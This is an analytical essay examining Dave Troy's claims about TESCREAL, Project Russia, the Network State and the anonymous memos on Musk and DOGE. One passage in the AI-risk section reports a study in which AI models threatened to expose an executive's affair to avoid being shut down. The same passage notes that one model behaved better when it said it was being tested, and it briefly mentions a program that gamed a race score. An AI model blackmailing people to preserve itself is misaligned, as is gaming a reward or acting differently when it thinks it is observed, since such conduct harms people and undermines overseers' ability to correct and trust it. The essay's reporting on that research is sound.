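Troy overstated longtermism when he presented it as a drive to maximize the number of "intelligences" in the universe. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill defends the milder view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which people can accept without wanting as many minds as possible. Troy's version is closer to a 2003 essay in which Bostrom estimated how many potential lives would be lost with each delay in settling space, although Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction mattered far more than speed.

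The Russian link is mainly Troy's contribution. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres specified "modern" cosmism, a recent movement that borrowed from the Russian one. Troy put the older Russian thinkers at the center and called the TESCREAL ideologies "integral to the Eurasianist worldview". Eurasianism holds that Russia leads a distinct civilization opposed to the liberal West. He pointed out that Vernadsky had influenced Vaino and Tsiolkovsky had influenced Elon Musk.

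But anyone who builds rockets uses Tsiolkovsky's equation, which relates a rocket's gain in speed to the fuel it burns, and Musk could admire Tsiolkovsky for that alone. Eurasianists and transhumanists also want very different things. Russian traditionalists condemn the West as godless and materialist, while Torres traces the TESCREAL movements to atheists looking for a substitute for religion. Some members of those movements may well be hostile to democracy, as Troy says, but they could have developed that hostility without help from Moscow.

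### Troy on the risks of AI

Troy ended the column by arguing that the biggest risk from AI at that moment was that alarmists would use fear of it to push through sweeping policies. But one of his own sources, the TESCREAL critic Torres, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as Brennan points out. Troy had blamed that policy on TESCREAL's followers.

Troy summed up Yudkowsky's position as a belief that AI will probably wipe out humanity and that "we should bomb data centers" to stop it. The first half is accurate, but the second leaves out the treaty Yudkowsky proposed and makes his position sound like a call for sabotage. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the training of large AI systems, which governments would enforce with an airstrike on a rogue data center if nothing else worked. The proposal is extreme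 and could start a war, but it is for states to enforce a shared rule, as Brennan notes in comparing it with the calculations that nuclear powers have made since 1945.

Troy's warning about policy depends on his statement that there was "no empirical evidence" for fears that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, since sweeping policies might be justified if the danger is real. He was right in 2023 that nobody had observed such a machine, and most of the case for worrying was theoretical. But there was already some evidence for one part of the argument, that AI systems can pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead drove in circles collecting points.

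Much more serious evidence has appeared since. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models. In one scenario a model handled email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's own, often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and still made the threat.

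A capable AI system can therefore choose a harmful act, at least in a simulation, even when it can recognize the harm. That is part of what Yudkowsky and others had warned about, and it makes Troy's statement out of date. It still falls far short of showing that AI will wipe out humanity. The researchers invented the scenarios, left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and reported no evidence of such behavior in real use. But Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real, so good behavior in a test may not reliably predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

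### Project Russia

In late 2024 Troy wrote about Project Russia, a series of books that the large Moscow publisher EKSMO brought out between 2005 and 2010. In *The Wide Angle*, he said the books present democracy as decadent and easy to manipulate, and predict the collapse of the dollar. They also predict that after a "controlled global collapse", an enlightened elite will rule a state above all nations, with a single religion and a "Prince-Monk" at its head. Troy considered the series a guide to Putin's aims and actions.

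The evidence that the Russian government backed the books is weak. The first book was anonymous, and Troy relies on Russian bloggers who named Yuri Shalyganov as the main author in 2010. He reports a rumor that Shalyganov had ties to the FSB, Russia's security service, and says many people believed the Kremlin had commissioned the books. He says they reached at least three million people, but their popularity doesn't show that they were government policy. The series also had a rival in the Russian Doctrine, a program that the Russian conservative Vitaly Averyanov had helped to write. Averyanov was already comparing the two in 2007.

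Troy also linked the series to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. He wrote that Johnson had ties to the energy company American Ethane, and that one of its major shareholders, Mikhail Yuriev, had written part of Project Russia. Even if these claims are correct, they connect Johnson to the books only through a shareholder in the company. Troy offers no evidence that Johnson knew of the books or agreed with them.

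Troy also used the column to predict that the first half of 2025 would bring tariffs, mass firings of federal workers, severe budget cuts, a possible default on the national debt and an assault on the dollar. He wondered whether Trump would use recess appointments to install his cabinet without Senate votes. The tariffs and firings came, and the dollar lost about a tenth of its value against other major currencies. But the government did not default, and the cabinet took office through ordinary Senate votes. The correct predictions only weakly support the theory, because Trump had campaigned on tariffs and a smaller civil service. A default or recess appointments would have been stronger evidence.

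Scholars of Russia give ideas a real but more limited role. Laruelle (2025), in *Ideology and Meaning-Making under the Putin Regime*, argues that the regime is neither merely a cynical kleptocracy nor the product of Putin's "grand Machiavellian designs". Her opinion has particular weight here because Troy relies on her earlier work for his account of Cosmism. The Russia Program's *What role did ideology play in triggering Russia’s invasion of Ukraine?* describes how the regime drew on hawkish thinkers who had been marginal in the 1990s to justify authoritarian rule and an aggressive foreign policy.

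A government that picks ideas to justify what it already wants will often sound like the people who wrote them. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *The "Russian Hawks" and the Kremlin* gives the example of Alexander Prokhanov, a nationalist writer who has received state honors and whose work Putin evidently knows. Prokhanov could have received those honors whether he shaped Putin's policies or only helped to defend them. The resemblance between the Project Russia books and Russian policy also fits either explanation. To tell which is right, a researcher would need records of how officials made their decisions, or a case where they followed the books against their own interests.

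Troy's newsletter, America 2.0, described the series as "all but unknown to Western analysts". That December, he used AI-generated hosts for a podcast episode about it because he couldn't find other experts who were available, according to America 2.0's *Podcast Episodes*. He later discussed the series in *Could Project Russia Destroy the West?*, an interview on the website of RUSI, a British defense think tank, and proposed a new coalition of democracies in response.

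### "How to Understand America's Failure"

Troy kept returning to gold. In February 2025, when Trump and Musk were calling for an audit of the reserves at Fort Knox, Troy (2025) told the story of Peter Beter, a lawyer who had claimed in 1971 that the vaults were empty. Two weeks later he tried to fit all his themes together. Trump had just quarreled with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in the Oval Office, and Troy (2025), in *How to Understand America’s Failure*, offered thirteen explanations for the change in American policy. They fall into four groups:

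- **Russia:** its capture of the presidency, Project Russia, the reforms of the 1980s as a deception, and Eurasianism
- **Money:** hostility to central banks, Christian support for "Biblical money", and the cryptocurrency industry's spending on elections
- **Ideas about technology and hierarchy:** TESCREAL and Cosmism, eugenics, Curtis Yarvin's case for replacing democracy with a kind of monarchy, the Network State movement to found new countries online, and technocracy
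- **Institutions:** the capture of courts, intelligence agencies and the media

He called Russia's capture of the presidency the most direct cause. He meant that Russian intelligence had cultivated Trump over many years and then backed him, with support from China and from factions in the United States.

The public record supports less than that. In *“Russiagate” rides again?*, a post on a University of Vermont blog, Ivakhiv (2024) considers it more or less established that Trump's associates had unusually close contacts with people tied to the Russian state. Ivakhiv also says that Democrats promoted the more extreme claims because it suited them. Special counsel Robert Mueller reported in 2019 that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election on a large scale, but his investigation did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired with Russia.

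"Capture" is a stronger claim than contact or interference because it implies that Russia can direct the president's actions. Trump's hostility to Zelenskyy is consistent with that, but also with a president who dislikes alliances and admires Putin for reasons of his own. A better test is whether he acts against what Russia clearly wants. In October 2025 his administration imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which is hard to explain if Moscow controlled him.

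Troy turned to Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, for the longer history. Golitsyn claimed that the Soviet leadership had planned perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform program, as early as 1959 to weaken the West. Troy thought Golitsyn's predictions held up well, but he objected that Russian leaders had made too many mistakes to be following a master plan, that the plan was 25 years late, and that it no longer seemed to have anything to do with communism.

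These objections are more serious than Troy acknowledged. If the collapse of the Soviet Union counts as a success for a Soviet plan, it is hard to imagine what would count as a failure. Golitsyn also claimed that the split between the Soviet Union and China was staged, although their troops killed one another on the border in 1969.

At the start of the essay, Troy warned readers against "mastermind syndrome", the belief that one powerful group controls events. He partly followed his own advice by giving many causes, criticizing Golitsyn's master plan and cautioning against easy comparisons with the Nazis. But he brought Project Russia into four of the thirteen explanations, including the two about gold and central banks. In closing, he wrote that Trump, Putin, Musk and others wanted to replace government-issued money with a new global financial order, under a monarchy above all nations. This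 claim is close to the plot of Project Russia, and it attributes a single purpose to people whose aims he had kept separate for most of the essay.

A list of thirteen causes is also hard to prove wrong, because refuting one leaves twelve others. Troy said that they came in no particular order, and apart from calling the first the most direct, he did not say how much each had contributed. The list can help readers find subjects worth investigating, but it doesn't show which causes would have changed the outcome had they been absent.

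It is unclear whether Troy kept writing his Spectator column after March 2025. By then he was publishing much of the same material himself, and the note at the end of the essay described him as publisher and editor of America 2.0.

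## America 2.0, the podcast and the Network State, 2022 to 2026

Alongside his Spectator column, Troy built up a podcast, a news site with an email newsletter, and a social media server. He has run the podcast, *Dave Troy Presents*, since early 2022. He usually interviews one guest for an hour or more and posts a summary and timed chapters with each episode.

The news site, America 2.0, followed in about November 2024. Troy reported nearly 6,000 email subscribers after three months, without saying how many paid. According to America 2.0, he owns and controls the publication, subscriptions fund it entirely, and the most important articles stay free. The site runs on Ghost, publishing software that takes no share of subscription income. Its account on Substack, a rival newsletter service, carries only a feed of articles.

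Troy's server, Toad Social, was already running by then. It is part of Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that exchange posts. He aimed it at people interested in journalism and democracy, and he asks users to contribute to its upkeep.

Troy had an editor at the Spectator, but he is the only editor named at America 2.0, and small errors suggest that nobody else regularly checks the copy. For example, the notes to his interview with Dina Khapaeva, a scholar of Russian culture, call her "Dr. Penkrmanova" partway through. Transcription software probably wrote the notes, and the error is harmless, but a second reader would have caught it.

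One of the site's first publications was a guide to financial instability, which Troy kept updating. Days before the 2024 election, he had said in The Jack Hopkins Show Podcast's *Amidst Crisis* that a default on the national debt could cost the world $15 trillion, several times the cost of COVID-19. He attributed the figure to Moody's, but Moody's economists had estimated a loss of American household wealth, mostly from falling share prices, whereas estimates of the pandemic's cost usually measure lost production.

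### Guests on the podcast

Troy tends to invite people whose research he can use in his own arguments. In the first season he talked for 97 minutes with Raymond Craib, a historian at Cornell University, about libertarian exit, the idea that people should leave a government they dislike for a competing one rather than try to change it by voting. Craib's book *Adventure Capitalism* covers the Republic of Minerva, which American libertarians declared in 1972 on a reef in the South Pacific. Tonga claimed the reef within months, and the republic collapsed. Such cases support Troy's view that people have been attempting this kind of exit for decades, and show that a tiny new country can survive only if its neighbors allow it.

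In February 2025 Troy interviewed Benn Steil, an economist and historian who had written a biography of Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's vice president and a candidate for president in 1948. In his notes, Troy calls Wallace the first presidential candidate "groomed by the KGB" and Trump a later one. Steil's research on Wallace cannot establish anything about Trump, and the KGB did not exist until 1954.

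A month later his guest was Gil Duran, a journalist who writes a newsletter about Silicon Valley's politics. The notes to Dave Troy Presents' *The Nerd Reich with Gil Duran* (2025) describe the Network State as a movement to dismantle the American government, and mention a discussion of how to stop it. Troy had recommended Duran's work a few months before, and Duran had just shared a memo that Troy published. Two people who agree so closely can explain a subject well but are unlikely to find the faults in each other's case. A supporter of the movement might have disputed that it wants to dismantle the government.

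### The Network State

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposed network states in his 2022 book *The Network State*. In his plan, a network state starts as an online community whose members share a moral purpose and can act together. The members begin to meet in person, build an economy around cryptocurrency and pool their money to buy property in several countries. They also publish figures for their population, income and land that outsiders can verify. When the numbers are large enough, they seek recognition from existing governments.

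Srinivasan argues that old governments are very hard to reform, and that people should be able to found a country as they can already found a company or a currency. He does not ask anyone to overthrow a state. Every member of the new society would have chosen to join and could leave, which he thinks would give it fuller consent than a democracy in which 51 percent of voters can overrule the other 49. He also points out that many recognized countries have fewer than a million people, which is small compared with a successful online community.

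Troy went to the movement's first conference, in Amsterdam in October 2023, and described it about a year later in America 2.0's *Decoding the "Network State"*. The audience was overwhelmingly male, and a group of admirers gathered around Patri Friedman, one of the movement's leading thinkers. Most of the talks were about shared housing, meetups and building technology. Troy, who had co-founded a coworking space in Baltimore, recognized much of this from the late 2000s.

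He traces the underlying idea to Friedman's grandfather, the economist Milton Friedman, whose 1980 book and television series *Free to Choose* argued that markets could improve schools, welfare and housing. Patri Friedman applied competition to government by promoting seasteading, the building of settlements in international waters that could claim sovereignty. Peter Thiel helped fund it. Yarvin imagined a "patchwork" of small states, each under an all-powerful chief executive, whose residents could leave but not vote. Srinivasan then turned the idea of exit into a movement with conferences and a school near Singapore for about 150 students.

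This history traces one idea soundly, but the people in it disagreed about a great deal. Milton Friedman wanted an elected government to do less, but he expected it to keep making the laws that markets worked within. Yarvin wants rulers nobody can vote out. Srinivasan's communities could in principle hold elections if their members wanted them.

They do share the assumption that people can discipline a government by leaving it. If moving would cost a family $30,000 and the family expects to stay for ten years, a government could charge it almost $3,000 a year more than a competitor for the same services before moving became worthwhile. Supporters of exit can reply that governments fear losing even a few taxpayers. But the people who can move most easily are usually rich, so they would get the best terms. A family with children in school or an elderly parent nearby would have neither a vote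 nor a practical way to leave.

Troy sees the same impulse in California Forever, a planned city near San Francisco, and in Saudi Arabia's NEOM, English freeports and special zones in Honduras. But NEOM belongs to an absolute monarchy, while an English freeport is a customs and tax zone that Parliament can abolish. Honduras is the best test of exit. A 2013 law let investors run zones with their own business regulations, and an American-backed company opened one called Próspera on the island of Roatán. Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court later ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera's developers responded with a claim for nearly $11 billion under an international trade agreement, so they relied on states both to permit the zone and to protect it.

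Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that technology billionaires gain more power by capturing states than by leaving them. Founders can pursue political projects at the expense of profit because they often hold special shares that other investors can't outvote. The paper's example is Praxis, a company that seeks to govern its own territory. Its founder went to Greenland to try to buy it. When that failed, technology billionaires, who had given nearly $400 million to Trump's campaign, encouraged his administration to acquire the island. Cohen (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, also argues that these billionaires capture regulators differently from other capitalists.

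This research supports Troy's warning about the movement's influence, including the connection he drew between the Network State and Trump's interest in Greenland. It fits less well with his description of Srinivasan's movement as another attempt at exit, because people who want to leave a government have little reason to take it over.

Troy also mistakenly wrote in the article that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had called for "tech Zionism" in San Francisco, with loyal "grays" wearing symbols to recognize one another. Srinivasan had called for this, as Duran had reported in *The New Republic*, in an article that Troy linked to directly below the error.

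### The dollar and Russia

Troy concluded that the Network State "aids our adversaries", based mainly on two talks at the Amsterdam conference. Kathleen Tyson proposed a return to gold as the basis of international money. Peter St. Onge predicted that the current system would collapse and preferred a gold-backed currency from the BRICS countries to the dollar. The BRICS group includes Russia and China. Troy called these perhaps the most telling talks of the conference, though he said most speakers had discussed other things.

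He also wrote that the ideas came "straight out of" *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery that first appeared in Russia in 1903. The comparison is backwards on gold, because the forger has the imaginary Jewish conspirators say that the gold standard ruined the states that adopted it.

In an interview on *The Home Front with Reed Galen*, Troy (2025) told Galen, a co-founder of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, that Russia, China and American conservatives share a grievance about fiat currency, which is not backed by gold. He said they "have found each other, and are working towards a common goal".

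American supporters of gold and the governments of Russia and China have different grievances about the dollar. The gold supporters object to fiat money because governments can create as much of it as they like. Russia and China both issue fiat money and want to keep control of it, and China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021. They resent America's power to cut foreign banks off from the dollar. The gold supporters want no government to control money, while Russia and China want more control over their own, so they would disagree about what should replace the dollar.

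A weaker version of Troy's claim is much easier to defend. Russia would gain if fewer countries needed dollars, because American sanctions would lose some of their force. A campaign against the dollar could therefore help Russia even if nobody in it wished to. But the campaign would have to succeed, and the politicians and investors Troy worries about have often supported the dollar. In November 2024 Trump threatened the BRICS countries with 100 percent tariffs if they created a rival to it. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive who became Trump's adviser on cryptocurrency, promoted stablecoins, digital tokens that add to demand for dollars and short-term US government debt because companies back them mostly with those assets.

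Technology companies also have a large financial interest in American power. Atal and colleagues write that Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX and OpenAI are seeking Department of Defense contracts as rivalry with China grows. Thiel co-founded Palantir and backed Anduril. His politics may be bad for American democracy, but both companies profit from arming the United States against the countries Troy says Thiel is helping.

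Troy wrote that *if* the world faces an absolute conflict with one winner and one loser, the Network State is on the wrong side. That division into two camps comes from the Project Russia books. A reader who doesn't accept it can still oppose the Network State for being undemocratic.

### The anonymous memos

In February 2025 America 2.0 published two anonymous memos about Elon Musk, then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's project for cutting federal spending and staff. Both memos are dated February 5, and Troy says they were published that day. Byline Times' *Silicon Valley Whistleblowers Warn Elon Musk ‘Hijacking’ Republicans* (2025) says the first was published on February 7.

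*Capture of U.S. Critical Infrastructure by Neoreactionaries* (2025) said that Musk's allies had taken over the government's personnel office, given power to young staff without security clearances and gained access to the Treasury's payment systems. It also raised the fear that Musk would buy TikTok. It linked all this to neoreaction, the movement around Yarvin. Perhaps to persuade Republicans, it warned that Trump could become Musk's hostage, and it asked Congress to investigate.

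The second memo, *The Imminent Neoreactionary Threat to the American Republic* (2025), describes events as a coup in four steps:

1. Unelected people rapidly take state power.
2. They seize critical infrastructure, which now means databases and payment systems more than buildings.
3. They use it to disable their opponents.
4. They change the rules so that voters can't easily undo the result.

The writers acknowledged that an elected president had invited Musk in. This is a serious problem for their argument, because every White House aide is unelected, and an aide carrying out a president's wishes may break the law without staging a coup. The aide's actions would be much closer to a coup if the president could no longer remove him. Trump evidently could do without Musk, who left the government at the end of May 2025 and was publicly quarreling with him within days. TikTok's American business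 went to a group of investors that included Oracle.

The warnings about data were better founded. Treasury officials later told a federal court that they had mistakenly given a DOGE employee, Marko Elez, permission to alter a payment database, but had found no sign that he used it. The officials did not confirm the second memo's report that Musk's staff were already changing the payment software.

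It is unclear how much any of this owed to Yarvin. The second memo compares Musk's actions with a plan Yarvin published in 2022, which included purging the civil service, ignoring the courts and closing universities and news organizations. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* quotes a senior adviser who told the Washington Post that everyone in policymaking roles had read him. But it cautions that Yarvin "did not devise a master plan implemented through DOGE", and reports that he had not met Musk as of January 2025 and gave the administration a C-minus that March. The first memo concedes that conservatives had wanted to shrink the civil service long before Yarvin began to write.

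Nobody has publicly established who wrote the memos. America 2.0's *The Four Memos Quietly Rocking Washington* describes the writers as formerly connected to neoreaction, and Byline Times reported that they included former technology leaders. The second memo credits a "broad, bipartisan, and decentralized network of experts", a different description, though some people could fit both. In The Nerd Reich's *Memo*, Duran praised the first memo but said he had no idea who had written it and was reluctant to share such documents. An editor's note in Social Policy's *The Imminent Neoreactionary Threat to the American Republic* repeats, without evidence, a rumor that Troy co-wrote the second memo.

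Both memos rely heavily on news reports and Yarvin's published writing, so the authors' identity matters less for the facts than the word "whistleblowers" suggests. The first memo quotes emails between Yarvin and his associates, but they come from a 2021 New York Times article. The authors' identity would matter if they had heard Musk or Thiel discuss a plan in private.

As the memos spread, some readers took them for leaked plans. The security analyst Malcolm Nance called one "the Silicon Valley Techbro plan to seize infrastructure and power". Troy quoted this in an article and added, "That is correct." Taken literally, Nance's description was wrong, because critics of the supposed plan had written the memo. Troy also corrected outlets that had said the memos leaked in late February. The Spectator reprinted the article as *The Four Memos Quietly Rocking Washington* (Troy, 2025), probably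 with little editing, since the text still said that the memos had appeared "here", meaning on America 2.0.

### Readers and recent work

The memos brought Troy's site more attention than anything else it is known to have published. Most of it came from outlets that already shared his alarm about Musk, such as Byline Times, Duran's newsletter and Hacking But Legal, which published *Neoreactionary Forces Are Capturing U.S. Government Infrastructure*. These outlets mainly summarized the first memo, so their coverage shows its reach but adds little evidence that it was right. The most useful challenge is The Bulwark's objection to the idea of a master plan, although it is about Yarvin rather than Troy.

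In 2025 Troy also began a series on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. America 2.0 introduced the third part that September with the question of whether Epstein had been part of a Russian war on the West.

*Motivated Reasoning and Confirmation Bias Drive Viral Claims of “Russian Bot” Declines* (Troy, 2026), published in October, is far more cautious about Russia. Ukrainian drones had hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and a chart from the internet company Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to nothing. People shared the chart as proof that Russia's social media bots had gone silent. Troy explained that it mostly showed visits by Yandex's web crawler, which collects pages for its search engine and had never posted on social media. The crawler had stopped because its computers had lost power or connection.

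He then looked for evidence that the rumor was true. A Polish group that follows about 500 pro-Russian accounts had seen normal activity throughout the strikes. A think tank watching nearly 10,000 accounts in German-speaking countries found no significant decline. These researchers could only count accounts they already knew about, so a hidden network might still have gone quiet. Troy allowed for this by saying that no measurable evidence yet supported the claim.

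Troy found one exception in Pravda, an automated network of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin articles in bulk. Its output fell by about half for about 13 hours after the third strike, then recovered. He suggested that the network had depended on something at Yandex and quickly found a way around it. The timing fits his explanation, but records of where the network kept its computers would be better evidence.
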